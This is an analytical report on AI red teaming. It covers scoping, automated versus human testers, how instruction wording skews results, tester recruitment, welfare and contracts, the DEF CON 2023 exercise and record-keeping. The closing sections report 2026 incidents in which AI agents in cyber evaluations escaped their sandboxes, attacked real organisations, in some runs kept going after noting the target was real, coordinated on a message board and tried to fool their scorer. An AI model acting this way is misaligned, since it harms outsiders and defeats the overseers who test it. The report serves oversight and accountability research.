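Some companies rely on fixing problems as users report them. Gaikwad grants that this works to a degree, but only for people whose complaints reach the company. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so they may never record a failure that affects people in a remote area, and fixing faults faster does not help those people.

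Majumdar and colleagues regret that red teaming has shrunk from questioning a whole plan to finding faults in a model. They think even a test before release usually comes too late, because many failures of AI systems originate in decisions made long before there was a model to test. They propose red teaming at two levels. At the level of the model, testers would keep looking for its limits and hidden risks, with more help from the communities it affects. At the level of the whole system, people from several professions would question the work at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

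At the start of a project, this wider team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what motives lie behind the project, who else it might affect and what the system must never do. Later it would ask who is missing from the training data, whether anyone would notice a slow decline in quality, and what will happen to users when the company switches the system off. Each level would inform the other. For example, if testers found that a model gave bad advice under pressure, the wider team would reconsider where the company planned to use it.

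*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that gives some idea of how to question a plan. Small groups of experts considered imaginary AI tools for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for germs. They first chose the most useful tools, then played villains deciding whether those tools would help them, and finally played officials who had to put the tools into service safely. As villains, they concluded that the tools were not much use for designing a dangerous germ, the risk usually mentioned in policy discussions. The tools were more worrying as targets, because someone could provoke false alarms to distract from a real attack. A red team given a finished tool might well have spent its time testing whether it could help design a dangerous germ.

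This was a pilot, and the only evidence that it succeeded is the organisers' own account. The first session was about which AI tools to build, so the pilot did not address the most radical question that Majumdar and colleagues raise, which is whether any were worth building.

Microsoft's experience suggests why most companies keep the scope narrower. Its red team has many products to test, and it only identifies risks, leaving the product teams to fix them. It saves effort by skipping some tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues see little point in testing a small model for attacks too elaborate for it to follow, or for expert knowledge of weapons that it is unlikely to have. A narrow test ends on a known date and can find faults that an engineer can reproduce. A team told to question everything would need access to managers, lawyers and budgets, and might finish with a list of concerns that nobody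 was responsible for addressing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies, and in none of them do they ask whether anyone should have built the product. Leaving that question out is defensible if someone else in the company asks it and has the power to stop the project. But a company is misleading when it cites the red team's tests as though they had settled the question.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would be hard to coordinate, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that much of the necessary software does not exist. They do not describe any organisation that has tried the whole scheme. But a modest version looks feasible. People who can reject the project would review it seriously once before anyone writes code, and narrow tests of whatever they approve would follow.

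### People, programs or both

People can attack a system by hand, or they can use a program to generate attacks and try them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for programs because skilled people find valuable failures but explore only a small part of the possible prompts, and others have difficulty reproducing their work. A program can also repeat an attack many times. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single attempt gives little evidence of how often the model fails.

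Programs have become very effective at attacking AI models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly by planting hostile instructions in material they read while working for a user. On scenarios from a public challenge in 2025, the attacker found more working attacks than the human red teamers had. OpenAI ran the comparison and reported the result itself, but it had not trained the attacker on those scenarios.

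Gaikwad accepts that programs win such contests but rejects the conclusion that people are no longer needed. Using a program to search a benchmark's list of harms more thoroughly will not reveal harms missing from the list. Gaikwad calls the difference between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap". OpenAI's attacker fits the argument, since someone has to give it goals, such as extracting private data.

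Gaikwad offers cryptography as a precedent. Automated codebreaking improved for decades without revealing that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computer or measuring the current it drew. Researchers with backgrounds outside the field's usual mathematics discovered this. The precedent is suggestive, but Gaikwad's experiment did not test the claim about programs, because it used translated prompts and no attacking program. Gaikwad says the claim would be refuted if a program confined to an English-centred list found local harms elsewhere as often as local people did.

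Current automated tools also have more ordinary gaps. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents a program that can pursue any goal its operator describes in words, but its makers neither trained nor evaluated it specifically for languages other than English. They also relied on other programs to check whether its attacks had worked.

Microsoft combines the two methods. Its software produces variations on attacks and scores simple results, while people choose the priorities, devise attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. The team asks experts to judge answers on medicine and other specialised subjects. This seems the sensible arrangement, as long as people spend their time extending the list of harms and leave repetitive work to the software.

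### What the instructions do to the findings

Once a company has made these choices, someone has to put them into words for the testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording matters. They began with 228 past exercises and methods, 38 using human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied in thirteen ways, including their length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. One just asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others were hundreds of words long.

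The researchers then ran a simulation with a language model in place of human testers. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had the model rewrite them to cover physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each version described the harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version used only that term, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison.

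This produced 45 sets of instructions. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five openly available models, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk named in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Risk named in full detail | 17.3% |
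| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The recovery in successes at full detail came entirely from attacks aimed at psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more detail meant fewer successes. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a grave physical harm triggers a model's refusals, while a narrow target in other areas leaves the attacker less to explore. The choice of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of model to attack (1.31). The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

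The features in the table do affect the results, but by one standard measure they account for only about 6 per cent of the variation. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the differences. A single model judged every answer. Above all, the organisations wrote these instructions for people, who may not react to them as a program does.

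Even so, the study exposes a weakness in any published failure rate. A company that wanted a low rate might get it by giving its testers a brief of medium length with a careful definition and no examples, and a reader who saw only the rate could not tell. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions with the results, or a description of the instructions if the exact words could help an attacker. They add that finding few harms in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

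### A scope for an insurer's assistant

An invented example shows how these choices combine. A health insurer plans to add a chat assistant to its members' app, using a language model from a large developer. Members can use the assistant to ask what their plan covers, look for a doctor or check on a claim. It can read their account records to answer them, but only staff can approve or refuse claims.

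The insurer cannot simply borrow somebody else's attacks. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that a failure rate for a bank's chatbot may mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking, and the same goes for insurance. So the insurer writes its own scope:

> For three weeks before launch, the red team will attack the complete assistant, with its filters running and a database of made-up members behind it. Testers will play hostile users who try to obtain records from another member's account, get medical advice that could injure someone who followed it, and make the assistant write abusive text. They will work in English and Spanish, the languages the insurer writes to its members in. They will devise attacks by hand, and a program will then try variations on each. The team will report every successful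 attack to the product manager.

This scope is respectable because it covers the whole product, includes a second language and combines people with software, but it leaves out some harmful errors. Suppose a member asks whether her plan covers a scan her doctor has recommended. The assistant misreads the plan and tells her it does not, so she cancels the appointment and her illness goes unnoticed for another year. She was not hostile, and the answer revealed no records, gave no medical advice and abused nobody, so a tester who came across it would have no reason to report it. The insurer also has little financial incentive to look for such errors, since it saves the price of the scan in the short run.

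The scope would also miss a harm to someone who never uses the assistant. Suppose a nineteen-year-old is on her mother's health plan. Her mother, logged in to her own account and meaning no harm, asks why the family's costs have gone up, and the assistant accurately replies that her daughter has begun to see a psychiatrist. The testers would not flag this reply because they are looking for records from a different account, and the daughter's records are in her mother's account.

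A program could try ten thousand variations on the listed attacks without producing either conversation. The insurer could cover both by adding two sentences to the scope, but someone would first have to think of these conversations. A call-centre worker who talks to members every day might, and so might a patients' group if the insurer let it read the scope before testing began.

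## Choosing the testers and the terms of their work

A company assembling a red team needs people who know how to attack a language model and people who know from daily life how the product could hurt someone. One tester may not have both kinds of knowledge. The company also decides how much of the system the testers can see and what they are allowed to say afterwards, and outsiders need to know these terms before they rely on the result.

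### Six kinds of tester

The table describes the usual arrangements. The entries are rough judgements, and individual cases differ a good deal.

| Testers | Skill | Knowledge of affected people's lives | Access to the system | Independence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Strong on how models work | Limited to the backgrounds of people the company hires | Deepest, including early versions | Low | Low |
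| Contracted firms | Often strong in security | Depends on whom the firm recruits | Whatever the client grants | Fairly low, since the client can end the contract | Low |
| Invited experts | Deep in one subject, often weaker at attacking models | Good if their work or background brings them close to the harm | Often before release, on the company's terms | Moderate, though many hope for another invitation | Usually limited by an agreement |
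| Crowdworkers | Little training | Potentially wide, but the task may not call for it | A chat window | Low, since the employer can easily replace them | Low |
| Public volunteers | Very mixed | Potentially the widest, if organisers recruit for it | Brief, and negotiated by the organisers | High for the volunteers, lower for the organisers | High about their own experience |
| Government institutes | Strong in the fields they hire for | Depends on their staff | By agreement, unless a law grants it | High towards the company, low towards the government | The government decides |

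A company's own staff are the natural choice for early tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also sees a use for them where trade secrets or legal problems make outside testers impractical. But employees may know little about languages, history, law or ethics, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies do not reward them for learning about these subjects.

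Inviting experts helps with this only if the company recruits them from outside its own industry. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but according to Gillespie and colleagues they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

Smaller companies may be unable to afford their own red team, so some hire the specialist firms that now offer the service. Developers also increasingly pass the work to vendors who employ data workers, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues warn that spreading the work across countries makes it hard to trace and makes it harder for the workers to claim legal protection.

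Testers' local knowledge can greatly change what a red team finds. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) gives early findings from a public exercise run by a Singaporean government agency. In one comparison, testers working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get past a system's safeguards, while testers working in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, succeeded immediately with one technique. A red team without a Khmer speaker would have reported only the English result. The agency has yet to publish its full analysis, and this is a single comparison.

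Some testers are recruited because they belong to a group that AI might harm. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will exploit them by asking them to relive their own mistreatment for the benefit of a product. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and attended three public exercises. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and observe that these events let people judge finished systems but give them no say in systems that companies are still developing.

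A government institute does not need the developer's money, though it may need the developer's permission to access the model. It may also have its own reasons to keep quiet about a bad result, such as national security or the hope of attracting investment.

### How OpenAI organised its outside testers

OpenAI began using outside red teamers with DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe the company's method as of November 2024.

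OpenAI's staff first decided which subjects to test, based on what they expected the model could do and what had gone wrong before. They then looked for people who knew those subjects. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model tended to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misleading or biased pictures. They also considered testers' age, gender, education, location and languages.

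The developer also chooses which version of the system to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows more of the underlying danger, but it is awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A later version with safeguards gives a better idea of the product, but it may still lack the monitoring that catches abusive customers. Only the released product is fully representative, and the public is already using it by the time testers can examine it.

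Testers received instructions and access to the model. A programming interface let them run many attacks automatically, while a chat screen showed them what customers would see. OpenAI usually asked them to record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating. Its staff then compared the findings with company policy and, if no policy applied, decided whether to write one. They also turned some findings into automated tests for later models.

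Testers discovered that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, and OpenAI built safeguards and a test for this. Other testers found a way around DALL-E's filter against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts increase trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". This is partly true, because the experts did not depend on OpenAI for their careers and could suggest new subjects to test. But OpenAI picked them, chose which version of the model they saw and decided which of their findings counted as breaches of its rules. Ahmad and colleagues also mention that early access can give testers an unfair advantage over competitors in their own research or business. That advantage also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

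Some of this is now dated, since OpenAI has trained a program to do much of the attacking. Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to free people for the most valuable work. They also expected that work to become harder, because a tester has to know more than before to judge whether a capable model's answer is dangerous. As a result, fewer people are qualified to do it.

Testers' contracts are much harder to find out about than the method. Ahmad and colleagues call for "fair compensation" but do not give a rate, and Zhang and colleagues complain that confidentiality agreements often hide the practice from researchers. The arrangements known from 2026 are mostly public, such as the Singaporean exercise and the bounties Anthropic paid for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and they reveal little about the terms on which companies hire testers privately.

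### The public exercise at DEF CON

The best documented public exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023. Three organisations ran it with White House support: Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that assesses algorithms; SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI; and AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models.

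According to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as possible. The challenges included getting a model to invent a mountain range, do faulty arithmetic or claim that one group of people was worth less than another. Participants held 17,469 conversations, about eight each, or roughly six minutes per conversation if nobody took a second turn. They submitted their successes to independent judges, who awarded points. The top three won graphics processors worth about $4,500 each.

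The organisers worked to recruit people beyond the usual participants. They brought in 220 community college students and others from 18 states, and a group called Black Tech Street took more than 60 Black and brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. Humane Intelligence designed the challenges "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society groups.

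Sources disagree on how many attacks worked. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports 2,702 successful conversations, or 15.5 per cent. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, of which the judges accepted only some. The percentage does not show which account is right, because 2,702 is 15.5 per cent of all the conversations either way.

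ITPro Today also gives the rates at which judges accepted submissions for particular challenges:

| Challenge | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Faulty arithmetic | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Favouring a minority group over a majority | 40% |
| Claiming one group is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

These rates overstate the models' weakness, because participants who failed could give up without submitting anything. They are more useful for comparing the challenges. Participants found it much easier to make a model produce false statements than hateful ones. One well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 attempts, but a plain question that contained a mistake often worked. When one participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's largest iron producer affected the economy,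 the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer of iron.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what their users already believe. A professional red team looking for hostile users could easily have missed this valuable finding.

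The exercise was much weaker as a way of holding companies to account. The published conversations did not show which company's model had produced which answer, according to the summary of Humane Intelligence's transparency report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). No company therefore had to explain a bad result in public. Comparing the models would have been unfair anyway, because some were research models with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection. Two of the companies, Google and Cohere, had employees among the report's authors, and all the partners could review it before publication, though the authors say they carried out the analysis independently.

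The organisers had promised the report for February 2024 and published it on 3 April, nearly eight months after the event. That is quick for academic research but slow for a safety warning, since companies often change their models within that time.

The companies' response is largely unknown. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written by a White House official, explained that the companies would receive the data so that they could improve their models. Some may well have done so, but the conversations did not include the companies' names, so outsiders could not check whether a particular developer had fixed a fault in its model.

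The organisers changed the format the following year. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 event as "less flashy and more procedural" and designed to imitate a realistic evaluation. It was also smaller. *To Err is AI* (2024) records 495 participants and 200 reports of flaws, for which the organisers paid $7,400 in bounties.

### Pay, publicity and the Sora protest

Prizes and bounties get a lot of testing done cheaply. In March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute held a contest with Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes, or less than three dollars per success. The participants may have enjoyed themselves, and some presumably wanted the practice or the reputation. But a contest that rewards successes pays nothing to a tester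 who searches carefully for a week and finds no fault, even though the developer would want to know that result too.

Gillespie and colleagues note that OpenAI featured red teaming prominently on the web page for Sora, its video generator, when it announced the model in early 2024. That November, a group of artists with early access opened the tool to the public without permission and published an open letter. They wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve anything they made with Sora before they could share it, and thought the programme had more to do with publicity than with art or criticism.

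OpenAI shut off access within hours. It replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists had no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. It also credited hundreds of artists with helping shape Sora's development, including its safeguards.

The reply partly answers the complaint about pay. Free use of an expensive tool is worth something, and an artist who owes no work in return is closer to a customer on a free trial than to an unpaid employee. But if testing was optional, the artists' participation is poor evidence that any testing took place. OpenAI can describe the programme as a free preview or as safety testing, but claiming the benefits of both is harder. If the artists' feedback helped build the safeguards, OpenAI received work it would otherwise have had to pay for.

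The approval rule matters more for accountability. OpenAI had good reason to control the output of an unreleased tool that could make convincing fake videos. The protesters weakened their claim to care about safety by letting strangers use it. But if a company must approve everything testers show, the public sees only what suits the company. A rule limited to dangerous or deceptive videos would have addressed the safety concern and left the artists free to publish their failed attempts.

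### What the work does to people

Red teamers try to produce material that most people would rather not see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes two testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote about a dead face that they expected to remember "for way too long".

The closest parallel to red teaming is content moderation. Moderators have reported insomnia, depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts after repeatedly viewing violent and abusive material, and some have sued their employers. Both groups often work on short contracts without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from talking about the job.

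Red teamers have to help create harmful material as well as read it. A tester may have to research how white supremacists talk, pretend to be one, coax a racist answer out of the model, record it and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and think it carries risks that content moderation does not. They cite an interview study in which testers felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after acting against their own principles, even for a good cause.

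Pendse and colleagues argue that people can feel guilty about mistreating a computer program. They cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though these were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment supports the idea that pretending can be upsetting, but it lasted only a short time. Pendse and colleagues also cite studies of soldiers who had killed people and slaughterhouse workers who killed animals, but those experiences are very different from typing messages to a chatbot.

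Nobody knows how common serious harm to testers is. Some testers describe symptoms of trauma, while the crowdworkers in a 2022 Anthropic study were mostly positive about the task. Both accounts may be accurate, since choosing a few mild topics is a very different job from spending months testing a model on child abuse.

Pendse and colleagues look for protections in other professions with similar demands. Actors use "de-roling", a set of routines for stepping out of a part, and then talk over the experience with others. A red teamer could do something similar by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks, or by imagining the malicious user as another person working alongside her. Managers can vary social workers' cases to prevent exhaustion, and a red team's manager could rotate assignments in the same way. War photographers learn to recognise their own warning signs, such as drinking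 more or missing deadlines, and reduce their exposure when they notice them. Content moderators make images smaller and turn off the sound.

Other proposals depend more on the employer. Companies could pay current and former testers to support their colleagues, keep counselling separate from management, and tell testers which safeguards resulted from their work. Pendse and colleagues also suggest a professional body modelled on the American actors' union, which could bargain for recovery time and arrange health insurance for people on short contracts. They think confidentiality agreements may cover the faults testers find but not how the work made them feel, so testers from different companies might be able to discuss those feelings. A tester relying on this would want a lawyer to read the agreement first.

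Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these protections on red teamers. The closest evidence they offer is a survey of content moderators. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers offered mental health services, but those who used the services were not significantly better off than those who did not. These results don't establish whether counselling or talking to colleagues helps, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, and people who feel well may be more sociable. A proper test would assign some red teams to a protection and compare them with others over several months.

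Employers can easily make the mistake of assuming that testers who don't ask for help are well. Gillespie and colleagues report that organisers have called red-teaming events safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Testers may have stayed away for other reasons, such as stigma or not knowing that the therapists were there. Regularly asking testers how they feel would produce better information, but it can turn into surveillance, and a company may not want a written record of harm for which it could be liable. An outside body could collect the answers and give the company only totals.

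### Contract terms that affect independence

**Payment** affects what testers look for. Testers paid for each success will pursue faults that are quick to find and easy to prove, while a fixed fee gives them time for difficult problems and no reason to exaggerate. A fixed fee does not remove the hope of another contract, and it offers little protection if the client can stop the work when it dislikes the findings, as the contractor who spoke to Ren and colleagues said his client had done. The contract should therefore require the company to pay the full fee even if it ends the test early.

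**The right to publish** is probably the term that matters most to outsiders, since they usually cannot learn about the others unless somebody discloses them. Companies have a sound reason to keep some details secret because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, publishing a new way around a model's safeguards could help people misuse it. But that risk does not justify hiding how long the testers worked, which version they saw, how many serious faults they found or whether the company fixed them. A company could give its red teamers the same freedom to publish criticisms that Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

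The access testers are given limits what they can conclude. They cannot vouch for the product if they saw only an early model, but testing only the finished product may not show them whether the model itself is harmless or a filter is blocking its dangerous outputs. A contract can name the versions the company will provide and require it to tell the testers about any major change before release. Otherwise the company might advertise the testers' approval of a system they never saw.

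A test may find nothing if it is too short. The English safeguards in the Singaporean comparison held for a little over an hour, so a 50-minute session like those at DEF CON might have ended before anyone got past them. Testers also need the model more than a few days before launch, so that the company has time to act on what they find.

Companies are likely to find control of scope the hardest term to give up, because doing so lets outsiders raise problems that nobody has budgeted for. OpenAI's staff usually chose the first subjects in 2024, though outside testers could broaden them. A contract could turn this permission into a right to record any serious harm, even if it is outside the brief. If testers lack that right, a company can rule an unexpected finding out of scope and omit it from the results, and a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot report it anywhere else.

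## Keeping records and preventing harm to outsiders during tests

Months after a red team finishes, a regulator may want to check a claim in a system card, or a lawyer may ask whether the testers tested for the failure that injured her client. By then the testers may have left and the developer may have replaced the model, so the answers depend on what the testers wrote down at the time.

A usable record describes every run separately, because settings can change from one run to the next.

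| What the record holds | The later question it answers |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and the software around it | Did the team test the system that the company released? |
| Settings, including time limits and internet access | Could someone repeat the test? Could it have affected anyone outside? |
| Which safeguards were on | Does a failure count against the model alone or the finished product? |
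| The full instructions | What did nobody ask the testers to look for? |
| Every attempt, with its time and outcome | How often did attacks succeed, and when did something start to go wrong? |
| Each judgement, who or what made it, and by which rule | Would another judge have called the same answer harmful? |
| Who allowed the test to start, continue or restart | Who has to explain that decision? |
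| Later changes to the system or the test environment | Does the result still hold? |

The record should include approvals, because a forum needs them if it wants to question the person who made a decision and not just the company. They are easy to leave out because the test runs just as well without them. The record should also include failed attempts, since otherwise nobody can calculate an attack success rate or tell whether a search that found nothing was long or short.

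### Tests that reached real organisations

During security tests in 2026, several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. These tests were capability evaluations, which are closely related to red teaming. The model was the attacker instead of the target, and the companies wanted to measure how well it could hack. Developers run both kinds of test before release and use the results to choose safeguards. Both can involve AI agents, which are models that work through a long task on a computer by themselves, and an agent that escapes its test environment can do the same damage in either.

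A developer can authorise an attack on its own model or test environment, but not on anyone else's computers that the agent might reach.

### The Irregular evaluations

Irregular, a start-up, supplies environments in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. Anthropic used them for exercises in which its model, Claude, had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

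Six runs involving three versions of Claude affected real organisations. Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents prove little.

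The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

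Anthropic's records were good enough for it to find the incidents in about a day when it searched them, but it had not been reading them closely enough to find the incidents in April. Its three-day delay in notifying the victims is also hard to defend, because a company whose credentials have been stolen would want to change them at once.

Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It accepts that both companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, monitored the logs during them and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Its instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors, and was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing,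 Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, adds that Anthropic paused AI training and made organisational changes.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed the incidents involving all three developers' models to the same fault. But The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular's spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had been affected.

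Irregular later investigated and published its findings, but they gave no total and used phrases such as "several" and "a handful". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complaining that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He pointed out that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way to verify them.

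The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed more about one of its own evaluations, in which Mythos 5, which had internet access, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. The institute named the models involved, said how many incidents there were and when it had detected them, and committed to an independent review. It told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people affected. This suggests that a tester can disclose these basic facts before every question is settled.

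### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself, so no outside evaluator shared responsibility for the test environment. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which agents must exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it gives customers, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The company's technical report, published in August 2026, describes the sequence of events.

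| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another in a shared software store and, in some cases, reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Caused an alert by probing the internal network | Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
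| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store, having already gained administrator-level control of it | Responders rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its developer; cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
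| 19–20 July | Caused another alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, recognised the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible |

Nine days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could not have worked this out alone. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence, which showed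 that credentials OpenAI found among its agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person had been told, both of which a record of approvals should show.

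The design of the test also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents with an impossible task kept working and increasingly tried methods outside the rules. If the test record had listed the tasks that no model had ever solved, someone might have removed them, or at least watched the agents working on them.

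### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restricted or removed its research systems' routes to the internet and expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the run continue after tracing the alert to the agents. The new rule protects outsiders better because staff are now expected to pause even when they are unsure whether an alert is real.

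OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but the company made it knowing what to look for, and in June its staff let the run continue despite an alert. OpenAI is also writing a protocol for who can pause a test, approve restarting it and notify affected outsiders.

Both companies stress that the safeguards in their public products would have made these incidents much less likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its agents with the instructions and software used in one of its products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This should reassure customers, but it does little to protect outsiders during a test, because evaluators turn safeguards off to measure everything a model can do. The test environment then has to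 provide the protection.

### Who investigated, and with what records

OpenAI led the investigation with help from outside lawyers and experts, an arrangement that may place some records under legal privilege. It also invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

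The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A company that believed OpenAI's explanation might only hide its answer keys better, which would not stop agents from trying to fool the scorer. Without the transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned its explanation.

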